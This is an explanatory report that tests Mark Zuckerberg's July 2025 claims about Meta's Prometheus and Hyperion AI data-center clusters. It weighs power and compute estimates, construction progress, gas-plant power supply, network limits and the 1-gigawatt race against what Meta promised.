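# Zuckerberg's July 2025 plans for Meta's Prometheus and Hyperion AI clusters

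## What Zuckerberg promised in July 2025

Prometheus and Hyperion are two groups of data centers that Meta is building for artificial intelligence. Prometheus is around New Albany, Ohio, and Hyperion is in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Each is a cluster, meaning many AI chips, in one or more buildings, networked so they can train a single AI model together. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, named both on 14 July 2025 in a short post on Threads, Meta's social network. He linked them to the goal of superintelligence, which he defined two weeks later on Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way".

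The newsletter issue *Links for 2025-07-16* (2025), by Axis of Ordinary, reproduced the post in full. After opening with hiring, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would "invest hundreds of billions of dollars into compute (computing power) to build superintelligence", adding, "We have the capital from our business to do this." He cited a report from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers, that Meta was on track to be the "first lab to bring a 1GW+ supercluster online". He said Meta was building "several multi-GW clusters". The first, Prometheus, was "coming online in '26", and Hyperion would "be able to scale up to 5GW over several years". Meta was also planning more "titan clusters", just one of which "covers a significant part of the footprint of Manhattan". He closed by promising researchers "industry-leading levels of compute and by far the greatest compute per researcher".

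Meta was behind its rivals when Zuckerberg wrote the post. Its latest family of models, Llama 4, had disappointed, according to Fortune's *Key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's memo on Meta's new superintelligence AI effort* (2025). Critics accused the company of publishing misleading test scores for it, and Meta kept delaying the release of the largest version, Behemoth. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025), the SemiAnalysis report that Zuckerberg cited, came out three days before the post. It attributes Behemoth's failure partly to a design that split long texts into blocks, so that the model lost earlier context at each boundary, and partly to a switch of training data in the middle of the run. According to the report, Zuckerberg had concluded that Meta was short of talent and compute.

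Zuckerberg began by recruiting. In a memo of 30 June he put all of Meta's work on large AI models into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and listed 11 recruits from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and elsewhere. He hired Alexandr Wang to lead it, whose company, Scale AI, had just sold Meta a 49% stake for $14.3 billion. One engineer from Apple got a pay package worth more than $200 million, as Bloomberg News reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta will build gigawatt-size data centers*. Meta was already spending more on compute, too. In April it had raised its guidance for 2025 capital expenditure (buildings, servers, networks and other long-lived assets) to between $64 billion and $72 billion, compared with $28 billion in 2023.

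### What he wrote and what others read into it

Zuckerberg himself gave no capacity for Prometheus. The 1 GW figure came from SemiAnalysis, and news outlets described the capacity differently. *Meta's Zuckerberg pledges hundreds of billions for AI data centers*, a Reuters report published in New India Abroad, called Prometheus Meta's "first multi-gigawatt data center". His wording allows that reading, since he described Prometheus as "the first one" of several multi-gigawatt clusters. *Zuckerberg* (2025), in the trade outlet Capacity, described "a 1GW facility" as if the figure were Zuckerberg's. ITPro's *Meta is working on a 5GW data center to supercharge AI infrastructure* also gave 1 GW but credited SemiAnalysis.

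Zuckerberg's 2026 date applied only to Prometheus "coming online". The version many readers took away, 1 GW in 2026, combines SemiAnalysis's number with Zuckerberg's year. On the 30 July call, he said of Prometheus, "we think it'll be the world's first 1GW+ cluster". He was now making the 1 GW claim himself, though with a hedge, and he had widened it from the first lab to the first in the world. He still gave no date for reaching 1 GW.

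Zuckerberg committed to even less on Hyperion. He said it would be "able to scale up to" 5 GW over "several years", which gives a maximum capacity but no deadline. The 5 GW figure was his; Patel and colleagues had written of a 2 GW cluster. A subheading in New India Abroad accidentally introduced a deadline by saying Hyperion would grow to 5 GW "over the coming year", while the text below it said "years".

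In an interview quoted by AI News (2025), Zuckerberg compared the land area of Hyperion's site with Manhattan's. Land area is a poor guide to computing power.

### How to measure a cluster

A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). A data center's size in gigawatts is the most power it can draw at once, not the energy it uses over time. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements, estimates that a one-gigawatt site needs about as much power as a city like San Diego. In July 2025 most data centers could draw a few hundred megawatts at most.

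A data center's power can be measured as IT power, which is what the computers themselves can draw, or as facility power, which also includes cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI estimates that facility power is 20 to 50% higher than IT power, so a site reaches 1 GW of facility power when its IT power is about 670 to 830 MW. Companies and journalists often don't specify which measure they are using, and whether a site near the threshold has reached 1 GW can depend on it.

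Neither figure measures compute, which analysts express in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds up the theoretical peak speed of all the AI chips at a site, in 8-bit operations per second, and divides the total by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Chips differ in how much they compute per watt, so a site with more power can have less compute. In Epoch AI's late-2026 figures, the Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, has more IT power than the Oracle site at Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI (1,037 MW against 824 MW), but less compute (818,000 H100-equivalents against 1,019,000).

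These figures are estimates, often made by counting the fans and cooling units outside a building and working back to the power inside. Epoch AI estimates that its figure for IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true one about 80% of the time. For a figure of 800 MW, the true power could be anywhere from about 570 to 1,120 MW.

Data centers open building by building over months or years. A cluster is partly online when some of its buildings have power and are computing, and at full capacity when all of its announced power is in use or available for use. The two are easy to confuse. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), published on Meta's engineering blog that October, describes the "first phase" of a "gigawatt-scale" cluster, where "gigawatt-scale" refers to the whole cluster rather than the first phase.

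A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose a company promises "1 GW in 2026" and plans ten identical buildings, each with 100 MW of IT power and 130 MW of facility power. On 31 December 2026, eight are running and two are shells with no chips installed yet.

| What one counts | Total on 31 December 2026 | At least 1 GW? |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power of all ten buildings, once complete | 1,300 MW | Yes |
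| IT power of all ten buildings, once complete | 1,000 MW | Yes, just |
| Facility power of the eight running buildings | 1,040 MW | Yes |
| IT power of the eight running buildings | 800 MW | No |
| Average draw, at 70% of running facility power | 728 MW | No |

Meta and a critic could use correct numbers to reach opposite conclusions about whether the company had succeeded. The range is even wider in H100-equivalents, since the same 800 MW would provide about 630,000 at New Carlisle's ratio of compute to power and about 990,000 at Abilene's. If Meta had promised only that the cluster would come "online in 2026", it would have kept that promise when the first building opened, with a tenth of the planned capacity.

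The size of Prometheus also depends on what counts as part of the site. It consists of 27 data centers on six campuses, according to *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, another SemiAnalysis report, by Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026). Five of the campuses are within 6 km of each other, and the sixth is 75 to 80 km away. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that the buildings of one data center are less than 10 km apart. That rule would exclude the sixth campus, which a count of everything on Meta's network would include.

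### The claims and what would make them true

The post and interpretations of it contain six main claims that evidence can settle, at least in part.

- Prometheus comes online in 2026. This is what Zuckerberg actually wrote, and the bar is low: some of its buildings must have power and be computing by 31 December 2026.
- Prometheus reaches 1 GW in 2026. Here the running buildings, not the planned ones, must add up to 1,000 MW by the same date. IT power is the stricter test and facility power the more lenient one. Since neither Zuckerberg nor SemiAnalysis specified which they meant, a fair verdict has to give both.
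- Meta gets to 1 GW first. The test is a race, so every site has to run on the same measure and under the same rule about distance. There is also a question of who may enter. "First lab" might leave out a site that a cloud company owns and a lab merely uses, whereas "the world's first" leaves out nobody.
- Hyperion can reach 5 GW. Taken literally, this needs land, power supply and permits for 5 GW, plus construction that is heading there. The stronger claim, that 5 GW will actually run, has no deadline, so Meta cannot have missed it by the end of 2026.
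- Meta spends hundreds of billions of dollars. The plainest threshold is $200 billion, which Meta would pass in about three years at the rate it was guiding to in mid-2025. The sum is in keeping with the plans. At the $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power that Epoch AI uses, 5 GW would cost $190 billion. One difficulty is that Zuckerberg promised the money for superintelligence, while Meta's capital expenditure also pays for the computers that choose posts and advertisements. Total spending can show that the amount is large enough but not that it all went where he said.
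- The money comes from Meta's own business. The post has only that Meta has the capital, which is a statement about means. Speaking to the news site The Information on the same day, Zuckerberg went further and said Meta could do it "all funded from the cash flow of the company", in the words that AI News quoted. On that stricter version, cash from operations has to cover capital expenditure, without new debt or outside investors. It did in the second quarter of 2025, when Meta had $8.5 billion left over after $17.0 billion of capital expenditure. But on the July call the finance chief, Susan Li, was already more guarded. Meta would pay for "some large share" of the next year's spending itself, she said, and was exploring ways to develop data centers with financial partners.

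### The most compute per researcher

The last line of the post is the hardest to check, and it was aimed at potential recruits. Patel and colleagues listed "unrivaled compute per researcher" as part of Meta's recruiting pitch, and Zuckerberg told The Information that it was an advantage "not just for doing the work, but for attracting the best people". The reasoning makes sense because researchers need chips to try out ideas, and other labs sometimes ran short of them, as Palazzolo noted in *Zuckerberg Says His AI Will Solve 'Simpler Things' Than Its Rivals*.

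But both the compute and the number of researchers in this compute-per-researcher ratio are uncertain. In the same interview, in a passage that Siegler quoted, Zuckerberg talked of competing for "50 or 70" top people. In September 2025, Li described TBD Lab, the lab's core unit, as "a few dozen" researchers and engineers (Singh, 2025, *Meta's TBD Lab research unit has 'a few dozen' researchers and engineers*). Meta Superintelligence Labs as a whole is much larger because it also includes the product teams and FAIR, Meta's long-term research group. In May 2026, Meta assigned about 3,000 engineers to write training tasks for its models, Kan and colleagues reported. Whether those engineers count as researchers is a matter of judgment, but it greatly changes the ratio. One million H100-equivalents come to 20,000 each for 50 people and about 330 each for 3,050.

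The amount of compute is no easier to determine, because Meta uses its chips for several purposes. SemiAnalysis wrote in *Meta Compute* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart, 2026) that most of the added capacity was going to the superintelligence lab. A good deal also goes to recommendation systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. A comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic would need the same breakdown for both companies. They rent much of their compute from cloud companies, and Epoch AI notes that the terms for any given data center are often secret.

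The best evidence for Zuckerberg's claim that Meta would have "by far the greatest" compute per researcher is the company's total compute. In July 2026 Kan and colleagues projected that Meta would have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of the year. Divided among a core team of a few dozen, that total would make the claim true almost automatically. But the projection comes from a commercial model, and a meaningful part of the compute will serve recommendations and generated advertisements. When Kan and colleagues counted only the big sites they could assign to the superintelligence lab, its training compute was "comparable" to that of the two rivals through 2026 and 2027. That would support Zuckerberg's claim only if one counts very few researchers. The lab's share could also shrink, because Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues had predicted a week earlier that Meta would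 soon rent some of its capacity to outsiders, most likely Anthropic.

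## Prometheus in Ohio: what is running and when it reaches 1 gigawatt

Prometheus is running, but at roughly half the size people expected for 2026. At the end of August, its working buildings had 471 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026), a building-by-building record of the site. That figure has probably risen since, because a second gas plant appears to have started by early November. The cluster will probably still end 2026 short of 1 GW, measured by either IT power or facility power.

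### Halls, tents and gas plants

In 2024 New Albany was a conventional data center site that handled web traffic, according to Lee and colleagues. Meta has since added whatever it could open quickly. Epoch AI counts 27 buildings along the town's business park, 18 of which are weatherproof tents. The other nine are solid halls, some of which belong to data center landlords. QTS owns one, and Vantage is building three more. Kan and colleagues also count 27 data centers, but their total includes the distant sixth campus, so the two lists probably don't match.

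Each set of six tents runs on its own gas plant next door instead of the public grid, while other buildings on the campus have grid connections, according to Cleanview's *Meta New Albany (Socrates)*. The pipeline company Williams built the first two plants, Socrates South and Socrates North, and its *Socrates Power Solution Facilities* lists each at 200 MW. The northern plant "will not be physically connected to the electric power grid", according to the Ohio Power Siting Board's *OPSB authorizes construction of Licking County power plant*, and the southern one is also off the grid.

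This saved Meta a lot of time. Socrates South opened 17 months after Williams first filed papers with the state, and construction took about 14 of those months. Fisher and Abi-Nader (2026) report in *Socrates South Shows the Benefits of Consumer-Regulated Electricity* that permitting alone typically takes 7.4 years for gas projects that join the regional grid. They campaign for off-grid power, so they have reason to pick a flattering comparison, but the gap is so large that a much less favorable comparison would still show a time saving.

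A tent with no grid connection can't operate until its power plant runs. On 18 May 2026, five of the six southern tents looked structurally complete, but none was operating, and Socrates South was still under construction. By the end of August, four southern tents were working. All twelve northern tents looked finished by then but were idle. Drone video from 19 August showed three small diesel generators running at Socrates North, but no turbines.

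### How Epoch AI estimates the capacity

| Date | Status | IT power | Facility power, with 20 to 50% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Estimated | 76 MW | 91–114 MW |
| January 2026 | Estimated | 368 MW | 442–552 MW |
| 31 August 2026 | Estimated | 471 MW | 565–707 MW |
| 30 November 2026 | Projected | 676 MW | 811–1,014 MW |
| July 2027 | Projected | 868 MW | 1,042–1,302 MW |
| July 2028 | Projected | 1,022 MW | 1,226–1,533 MW |

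The IT figures are Epoch AI's, and the last column applies the overhead range from the previous section.

Meta doesn't publish the power of each building, so Epoch AI estimates it from the cooling equipment. Satellite images show when a roof is complete, when cooling equipment is in place and when the builders have left. Epoch AI judged that Building 1 was operational in October 2025 partly because few cars remained in the main carpark. It estimates future opening dates from regulatory filings and the pace of earlier construction. At the gas plants, it counts turbines by their exhaust stacks, and it found seven at Socrates South in January 2026 and ten in March.

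The August estimate has better support than most, because heat is harder to misread than a finished roof. RAAD, which films sites from drones, captured infrared video of the southern tents on 31 August. The roof vents on four of the six were bright, and the other two were dark. Next door, turbines with a combined capacity of 138.8 MW were running, or 69% of the plant's 200 MW. Four tents out of six is 67%, so the two observations agree closely. (Fisher and Abi-Nader had written a day earlier that the plant was "delivering 200 MW", which seems to be its capacity rather than its output.)

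The November figure is a projection that assumes both gas plants are fully running and eight more tents have started, two in the south and six in the north. In the last drone images Epoch AI cites, taken on 8 September, Socrates North had all its turbines, but none was operating.

### Has Socrates North started?

The northern Socrates plant is almost certainly running. Williams (2026) announced on 3 August that phase one of Socrates was complete and that phase two was on track for the fourth quarter. Three months later its chief executive, Chad Zamarin, praised his staff for bringing Socrates "fully online ahead of schedule" (quoted in Thoelcke, 2026, *Williams Companies Stock Soars on AI Power Demand*). He didn't name the northern plant, but the southern one was already open, so "fully" is hard to read any other way.

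Zamarin was talking about a power plant, though, not the computers it feeds. Meta still has to have chips installed and working in the northern tents. Infrared images from November or December could confirm that, but the presence of roofs and turbines can't. Until then, 676 MW is a reasonable estimate for the end of 2026, although so far only the power supply has been largely confirmed.

### When it reaches 1 GW

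Epoch AI projects that Prometheus won't reach 1 GW of IT power until July 2028. At first sight, its facility power, which also includes overhead, could slightly exceed 1 GW in 2026, because 676 MW of IT power plus the maximum 50% overhead is 1,014 MW.

But the tents can't have that much overhead. Their power comes from two plants that can produce 400 MW together, so twelve tents can draw at most 400 MW continuously. (Cleanview estimates that the site also has 173 MW of batteries, which can cover a short peak but have to recharge from the same turbines.) The remaining 368 MW of IT power is in the six solid halls that were already running in January. Even at 50% overhead, those would draw 552 MW, bringing the total to 952 MW, just under a gigawatt.

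At a more ordinary overhead of 30%, the same buildings would draw about 880 MW.

Meta could still reach 1 GW of facility power by 31 December in two ways. Epoch AI may have underestimated the power draw of the solid halls, which would need to be 600 MW. That is 9% more than its estimate allows even at the maximum overhead, but well within its stated uncertainty. Alternatively, the first Vantage hall could open early. Epoch AI expects it to open on 15 January 2027 and estimates its IT power at 64 MW, enough to carry the site past 1 GW if overhead is near the top of the range. With 30% overhead, the site would pass 1 GW in April 2027, when the second Vantage hall is due. By July 2027, it would be above 1 GW at any overhead in the range.

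The last step to 1 GW of IT power depends on another gas plant, Socrates the Younger, because six of the northern tents need power from it. Farm and Dairy's *Ohio Power Siting Board approves fifth natural gas power plant* (2026) reports that Ohio regulators approved the plant in June 2026 and lists its capacity as 250 MW. Argus Media's *Williams to supply gas, power to meet Ohio demand* (2026) gives 340 MW, with service starting in the second half of 2028. If the plant is late, finished tents could stand empty for more than two years.

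### Joining the buildings

Having enough power in 27 buildings doesn't make them a cluster. The chips also have to exchange data fast enough to work on the same model, and Meta does this with a network in layers:

1. Racks. Meta links 72 GPUs (the chips that do the AI computing) so closely that they act as one accelerator. In the version that Lee and colleagues describe, the 72 fill two racks.
2. Regions. A region joins many racks within one data center room. A message takes between 1 and 10 microseconds to cross it.
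3. Aggregation within a campus. A layer of large switches connects up to five or seven regions, depending on which of two network designs the regions use.
4. The hub between campuses. This connects the aggregation layers to one another and can carry about 22 petabits (22 million billion bits) per second across Prometheus.

Kan and colleagues give those limits and delays. Capacity is scarcer at higher levels of the network. Meta wrote on its engineering blog that the typical "oversubscription" between a region and the aggregation layer is about 4.5 to 1, meaning the chips in a region could together send about 4.5 times as much data as the links out of it can carry. Software therefore has to keep most of the traffic local.

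The other constraint is distance, which more spending can't remove. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, or 5 microseconds per kilometer. A signal therefore takes at least 30 microseconds to cross the 6 km between the nearer campuses, and at least 375 to 400 microseconds to reach the far campus, 75 to 80 km away. The longer trip takes roughly 40 times as long as the slowest trip inside a region.

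Long cables also hold a lot of data in transit. When a switch at the far campus is filling up and signals the sender to pause, the signal takes 400 microseconds to arrive, and the data already in the fiber still has to land. On a single 800-gigabit link, about 80 megabytes arrive after the switch sends the signal, and the switch must store or lose them. Meta therefore uses switches with deep memory buffers on these routes.

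This matters most for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. In synchronous pre-training, each chip processes its own share of the data, and all the chips must combine their results before the next step begins, so one slow link can delay them all. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and learns from its scores, is less sensitive to delays because many copies of the model can attempt tasks separately and return their results when they finish. Kan and colleagues conclude that Meta can pre-train synchronously within one region and spread reinforcement learning much more widely.

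Lee and colleagues go further, describing the cluster as "functioning as a single machine" and predicting about a million GPUs "all functioning in lockstep". If Kan and colleagues are right, that can't mean a single synchronous training run across all the campuses. Prometheus would still meet the definition of a cluster, because its buildings can contribute to the same model, but adding a gigawatt of capacity at a distant site helps some kinds of training more than others.

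### What Meta has trained there

On 19 October 2026, Lee and colleagues reported that the first phase of Prometheus was complete and that Meta had trained its Muse models on it. These include Muse Wonder, a new family that Meta calls state of the art at "personal and professional agentic tasks", meaning work that a model carries out over many steps. Meta's use of the cluster to train its leading models is the best evidence that Prometheus is online, and it is enough to meet Zuckerberg's promise of "coming online in '26".

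The report also gives figures for goodput, the share of computing time that does useful work rather than being lost to faults, restarts and waiting. Meta achieved more than 85% in pre-training Muse Wonder and more than 90% in reinforcement learning. Up to 15% of the pre-training time was therefore lost, which wastes a lot of electricity on a cluster this size.

During those runs Meta got about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions. A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour, so at that rate a job with 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 28 minutes. Meta has since raised the figure above 54,000, which would lengthen the gap to about 32 minutes, but a job with a million GPUs would still be interrupted every three minutes or so. Reliability would have to improve a great deal before a million chips could usefully run in lockstep, even setting aside the delay in the fiber.

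Lee and colleagues call Prometheus "gigawatt-scale", but they give its current size in chips: "hundreds of thousands of GPUs", with a third generation of Nvidia hardware arriving soon. That fits Epoch AI's August estimate of 536,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes the site uses Nvidia's B300, which does roughly 2.3 to 2.5 times the 8-bit work of an H100, so its estimate would mean between 210,000 and 240,000 chips, each accounting for about 2 kW of IT power.

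A million GPUs at 2 kW each would need about 2 GW. This is a rough calculation, and newer chips may well draw more, but it suggests that the cluster Meta now has in mind is about twice as big as the one in Epoch AI's timeline and twice the "1-gigawatt of capacity" that Meta gave for the finished cluster in its post on the network.

### Who got to 1 GW first

By Epoch AI's figures, Amazon reached 1 GW before Meta. Its New Carlisle site has passed 1 GW of IT power, and therefore of facility power, which also includes cooling and other overhead. Oracle's Abilene site has 824 MW of IT power, which puts its facility power between 989 and 1,236 MW, so it has very likely passed 1 GW of facility power too. Prometheus was at 565 to 707 MW of facility power in August.

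The claim that Prometheus would be the world's first 1 GW cluster has therefore proved false. Meta could still be the first lab to reach 1 GW if only sites that labs own count, but it would have to show that it got there before xAI did with Colossus 2 in Memphis. That reading seems strained, because what matters to a lab is the compute it can use, and Anthropic can use New Carlisle regardless of who owns it. Some people have nonetheless treated the plan as fact. *Tell the Ohio Power Siting Board* (Becker, 2026), a campaign page against a new gas plant, described Prometheus in October as "the world's first 1 gigawatt (1000 MW) data center".

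Forecasters also overestimated how quickly Prometheus would grow. In July 2025 Patel and colleagues expected it to reach 1 GW by the end of 2026, which now looks slightly too optimistic for facility power and clearly too optimistic for IT power. In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast 1 GW even sooner, in May 2026. That month the site had 368 MW of IT power, or at most about 550 MW of facility power.

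The buildings were only slightly behind the forecast, and Meta had roofed ten of the twelve northern tents by 18 May. Using tents let Meta put up buildings faster than Williams could supply them with power, so a forecast based on the roofs was bound to give too early a date. Missing chips may also have contributed to the error, since nobody can count chips from above.

### A bigger plan

In July 2026, Kan and colleagues wrote that Prometheus had expanded "from an initial ~1GW to now >3GW within two years". The larger figure is planned capacity, and they noted that Meta had slightly less than 1 GW under construction there at the time. It's not clear whether "within two years" refers to how long the plan took to grow or how long Meta will need to build it.

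Williams wants to build another 500 MW gas plant in New Albany, NEO, which Becker describes as the fourth for Prometheus. In a May letter to regulators, Williams said construction would start in early 2027 and the plant would begin operating in the second quarter of 2028, according to New Project Media's *Williams to apply for 500 MW gas, 260 MW BESS project*. The Ohio Power Siting Board scheduled a public hearing for 6 October 2026.

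The four gas plants, including NEO, would have a capacity of 1,150 MW, using the lower figure for Socrates the Younger. The solid halls in Epoch AI's timeline, including Vantage's three, would draw roughly another 730 MW, assuming 30% overhead. The total would be nearly 1.9 GW of facility power, well above the original 1 GW, but Prometheus would need more than 1 GW beyond that to reach 3 GW.

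## Hyperion in Louisiana: construction, power supply and the 5-gigawatt target

Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, updated on 27 November 2026, lists no computing capacity in use at Hyperion yet and projects 1,117 MW of IT power at the end of 2028. Meta is putting up the buildings quickly, but their power plants take longer to build, and state regulators haven't approved most of the plants needed for 5 GW.

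### From 2 GW to 5 GW

Meta announced the campus in December 2024 as a $10 billion data center of more than 4 million square feet, on 2,250 acres at Holly Ridge in Richland Parish. In July 2025 it said Hyperion would reach 2 GW by 2030 and then keep growing. Goldman (2026) reports in *Meta's Hyperion AI data center will sprawl to four times the size* that Meta bought roughly 1,400 adjacent acres later in 2025. People at companies working on or around the site told her the land was for a second phase. Heavy equipment was already there in February 2026, although Meta had not announced any plans for the land.

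Meta confirmed the expansion in July 2026. Louisiana Economic Development announced in *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* that the campus will grow to nearly 10 million square feet and "5 gigawatts of IT capacity". That is a bigger commitment than Zuckerberg's post, which didn't specify whether it meant IT or facility power. With 20 to 50% overhead, 5 GW of IT power needs 6 to 7.5 GW of facility power. The announcement gives no completion date. The 5 GW is for the whole campus, described as "home to Hyperion", so Meta could use some of that capacity for other work.

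Zuckerberg had also written that one of Meta's planned clusters would cover a significant part of Manhattan's footprint, a description that Blum (2026), in *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus*, applies to Hyperion. In August 2025 President Trump held up a graphic of the data center laid over the island, which he said Zuckerberg had given him. The original site was 15% of the size of Manhattan, which has about 14,600 acres of land, and the enlarged site, at about 3,650 acres, is 25%. The comparison was therefore a stretch when Zuckerberg made it, but it is fair now if it refers to land. Even if all 10 million square feet of buildings were on a single floor, they would cover only about 230 acres, less than 2% of Manhattan.

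### What is standing

Workers began clearing the land in December 2024 and were laying foundations by October 2025. Satellite images from 19 September 2026 showed Buildings 1 to 3 complete, with their cooling nearly installed. Buildings 5, 6 and 7 had finished or nearly finished roofs. Buildings 4 and 8 were at an earlier stage, and Building 9 was only an outline on the ground.

In July Kan and colleagues counted 1.5 GW under construction at Hyperion, in three buildings of 400 MW and three of 100 MW. They call the larger three the biggest single data center buildings in the world. Epoch AI counts nine buildings rather than six, perhaps because work on some began later or because the two groups divide the structures differently.

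Those buildings would be able to draw the 1.5 GW once they were full of equipment, but none of that capacity was in use. Meta first had to finish the cooling, install the chips, connect them to each other and obtain the electricity.

### Why electricity sets the date

If Building 9 goes up as fast as the first three did, all nine could be structurally complete by late 2027. The power plants will take at least another year.

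Entergy Louisiana, the local utility, is building three gas-fired power plants for the first phase of the campus. Each has a capacity of 754 MW, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). They are combined-cycle plants, which burn gas in one turbine and use the hot exhaust to make steam for a second. This design uses less fuel than a simple turbine but takes longer to build.

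Two of the plants, together called Franklin Farms, are beside the campus and have a combined capacity of 1,508 MW. Construction started in December 2025, and Entergy expects both to come online in late 2028. The third will be at Waterford in St. Charles Parish and is targeted for the end of 2029. That site is close to New Orleans, at the other end of the state, although Epoch AI calls it "nearby", so its power will have to reach Hyperion through the grid.

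The fuel contract fits the same schedule. Bloomberg Government's *Entergy, Energy Transfer Sign Gas Supply Agreement in Louisiana* (2025) reports that the pipeline company Energy Transfer will start shipping gas for Entergy in February 2028. The initial volume is 250,000 million British thermal units a day. At the efficiency of a typical modern combined-cycle plant, that much gas could generate about 1,600 MW around the clock, so it is roughly the amount the two Franklin Farms plants need.

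Epoch AI ties its projections to the opening dates of Entergy's gas plants. The table compares Epoch AI's IT figures and Meta's 5 GW target with the new gas capacity Entergy plans to have by each date.

| Date | IT power | Facility power, with 20 to 50% overhead | New gas capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 1,117 MW | 1,340–1,676 MW | 1,508 MW |
| End of 2029 | 2,064 MW | 2,477–3,096 MW | 2,262 MW |
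| Full campus, no date | 5,000 MW | 6,000–7,500 MW | About 7,460 MW, if regulators approve seven more plants |

The 2028 figures are consistent, but the three new plants alone couldn't support the 2,064 MW of IT power in the 2029 figures. Even at the lowest overhead, Hyperion would need about 200 MW more than the plants can produce, and at 30% overhead the gap would be over 400 MW. Entergy could fill the gap from its other power stations or with purchased power.

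Epoch AI's projection for the end of 2029 is close to Meta's own guidance of 2 GW by 2030, which gave no date for switching on the first building. In November 2025, Epoch AI had forecast full capacity between late 2027 and early 2028. Construction doesn't seem to explain the slip of about two years, since the buildings have gone up fast. The old forecast put full capacity before the power supply would be ready, even though Entergy's dates for the three plants were already public.

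The wait lets Meta install newer chips. Epoch AI projects that Hyperion will have the computing power of 2.8 million H100 chips at the end of 2028, more than five times its estimate for Prometheus in August 2026. Hyperion would have more than twice as much computing power per megawatt as Prometheus.

### Could some buildings start sooner?

Hyperion doesn't depend directly on its new power plants the way the tents at Prometheus depend on theirs. Entergy's new plants will feed the public grid, which will supply the campus. A finished building could run on electricity from older power stations if the substation and lines were ready and Entergy had enough power to spare. Entergy had broken ground on a key substation by August 2025, and work on a high-voltage line of roughly 60 miles was underway by September 2026, according to *Two hearings stand between Meta and its power buildout* (Mckendry,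 2026).

Epoch AI's date is probably when Hyperion will reach its first gigawatt, rather than the earliest it could start operating. A few tens or hundreds of megawatts could well come online before late 2028.

One possible source of early power is Cottonwood, an existing 1.26 GW gas plant in Texas that Entergy wants to buy for $1.8 billion. Whether the purchase is mainly for data centers is disputed. Entergy denies that it is in *Supporting strong protections for customers*, saying that Cottonwood was in its supply plan before Meta was a potential customer and is needed for wider growth and to replace old plants. Even so, the plant would give Entergy more capacity to serve Meta before Franklin Farms opens. *Under pressure, Entergy looks to mitigate cost of $1.8B Texas gas plant* (Walton, 2026) reported that an analyst called the deal "increasingly in doubt" in July.

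### The other 2.9 GW

Epoch AI has projected dates for 2,064 MW of Hyperion's IT power. The remaining 2,936 MW of the 5-gigawatt target would need 3.5 to 4.4 GW of facility power, which Entergy plans to supply mainly with seven more gas plants.

Entergy and Meta announced plans for seven more power plants on 27 March 2026. They would add more than 5,200 MW, bringing the total to ten plants and about 7.5 GW, which is over 30% of Louisiana's existing grid capacity. Four would be near the campus and three in Pointe Coupee Parish, near the existing Big Cajun power station. Entergy also wants to build three battery projects and more than 250 miles of transmission lines. Meta has agreed to help fund up to 2.5 GW of renewable energy, and the package also includes money for possible nuclear projects, such as raising the output of Entergy's Waterford 3 reactor.

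In theory, ten plants are enough. With 5 GW of IT load and 30% overhead, the campus would draw 6.5 GW, leaving about 960 MW spare. That would cover one plant being shut for repairs but not two, so the campus would still need power from the rest of the grid at times.

None of the seven plants had regulatory approval as of early December 2026. The decision is up to the Louisiana Public Service Commission, which approved the first three plants 4-1 in August 2025. In December 2025 it adopted a "lightning directive", which spares utilities from having to test the market for cheaper or more reliable alternatives to large new projects. In April 2026 it voted 4-1 to fast-track the seven plants under this directive, as reported in WBRZ's *PSC votes 4-1 to fast-track Entergy's proposal for billions in energy investments* (2026).

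The final vote is due on 16 December. Opponents have asked a judge to stop it, arguing that the commission adopted the fast track without telling the public (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*). If the vote goes ahead, the commission's record suggests it will approve the plants.

Even after approval, the seven new plants would take years to build. If the first three plants open on time, the two at Franklin Farms will have taken about 40 months from approval and Waterford about 52. At the same pace, the seven new plants would open between spring 2030 and spring 2031. This estimate is rough, and building seven at once could well be slower, but it fits the 2026 to 2031 period for construction jobs given in Shreveport-Bossier Journal's *Entergy Louisiana, Meta announce massive expansion agreement* (2026). Hyperion would then reach 5 GW in about 2031 at the earliest,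 provided Meta also finishes enough buildings.

By November, Entergy had signed firm pipeline contracts for enough gas to supply ten new combined-cycle plants in Louisiana, according to Martucci (2026) in *Entergy sees progress on Arkansas data center deal, strong Q3 sales*. The pipeline expansion to supply the seven plants also needed federal approval, which its developer was seeking in August.

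Meta has enough land for 5 GW, but the three gas plants approved so far could support only about 1.5 to 1.9 GW of IT power by themselves.

### Who pays for the power

Entergy and Meta say that Meta will cover the full cost of the infrastructure it needs. They also expect the first agreement to save other customers $650 million over 15 years and the second to save them $2 billion over 20 years, for a total of about $2.65 billion. The savings include lower charges for storm repairs and grid upgrades, because Meta would pay part of those costs. Meta is also contributing $215 million to help with bills and make homes more energy-efficient.

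The main objection is that Entergy's other customers could have to help pay for the plants after those contracts end. Entergy promises that Meta will fund the plants "through its contract term", but gas plants last much longer than 20 years. Some of the units Entergy is retiring have run for more than 50. S&P Global puts the cost of the seven plants at $12.9 billion. If regulators spread that evenly over 30 years, $4.3 billion would be left to recover after 20 years. Meta could keep paying if it stayed, but if it left, Entergy would have to find new buyers for the power or ask its other customers to cover the balance.

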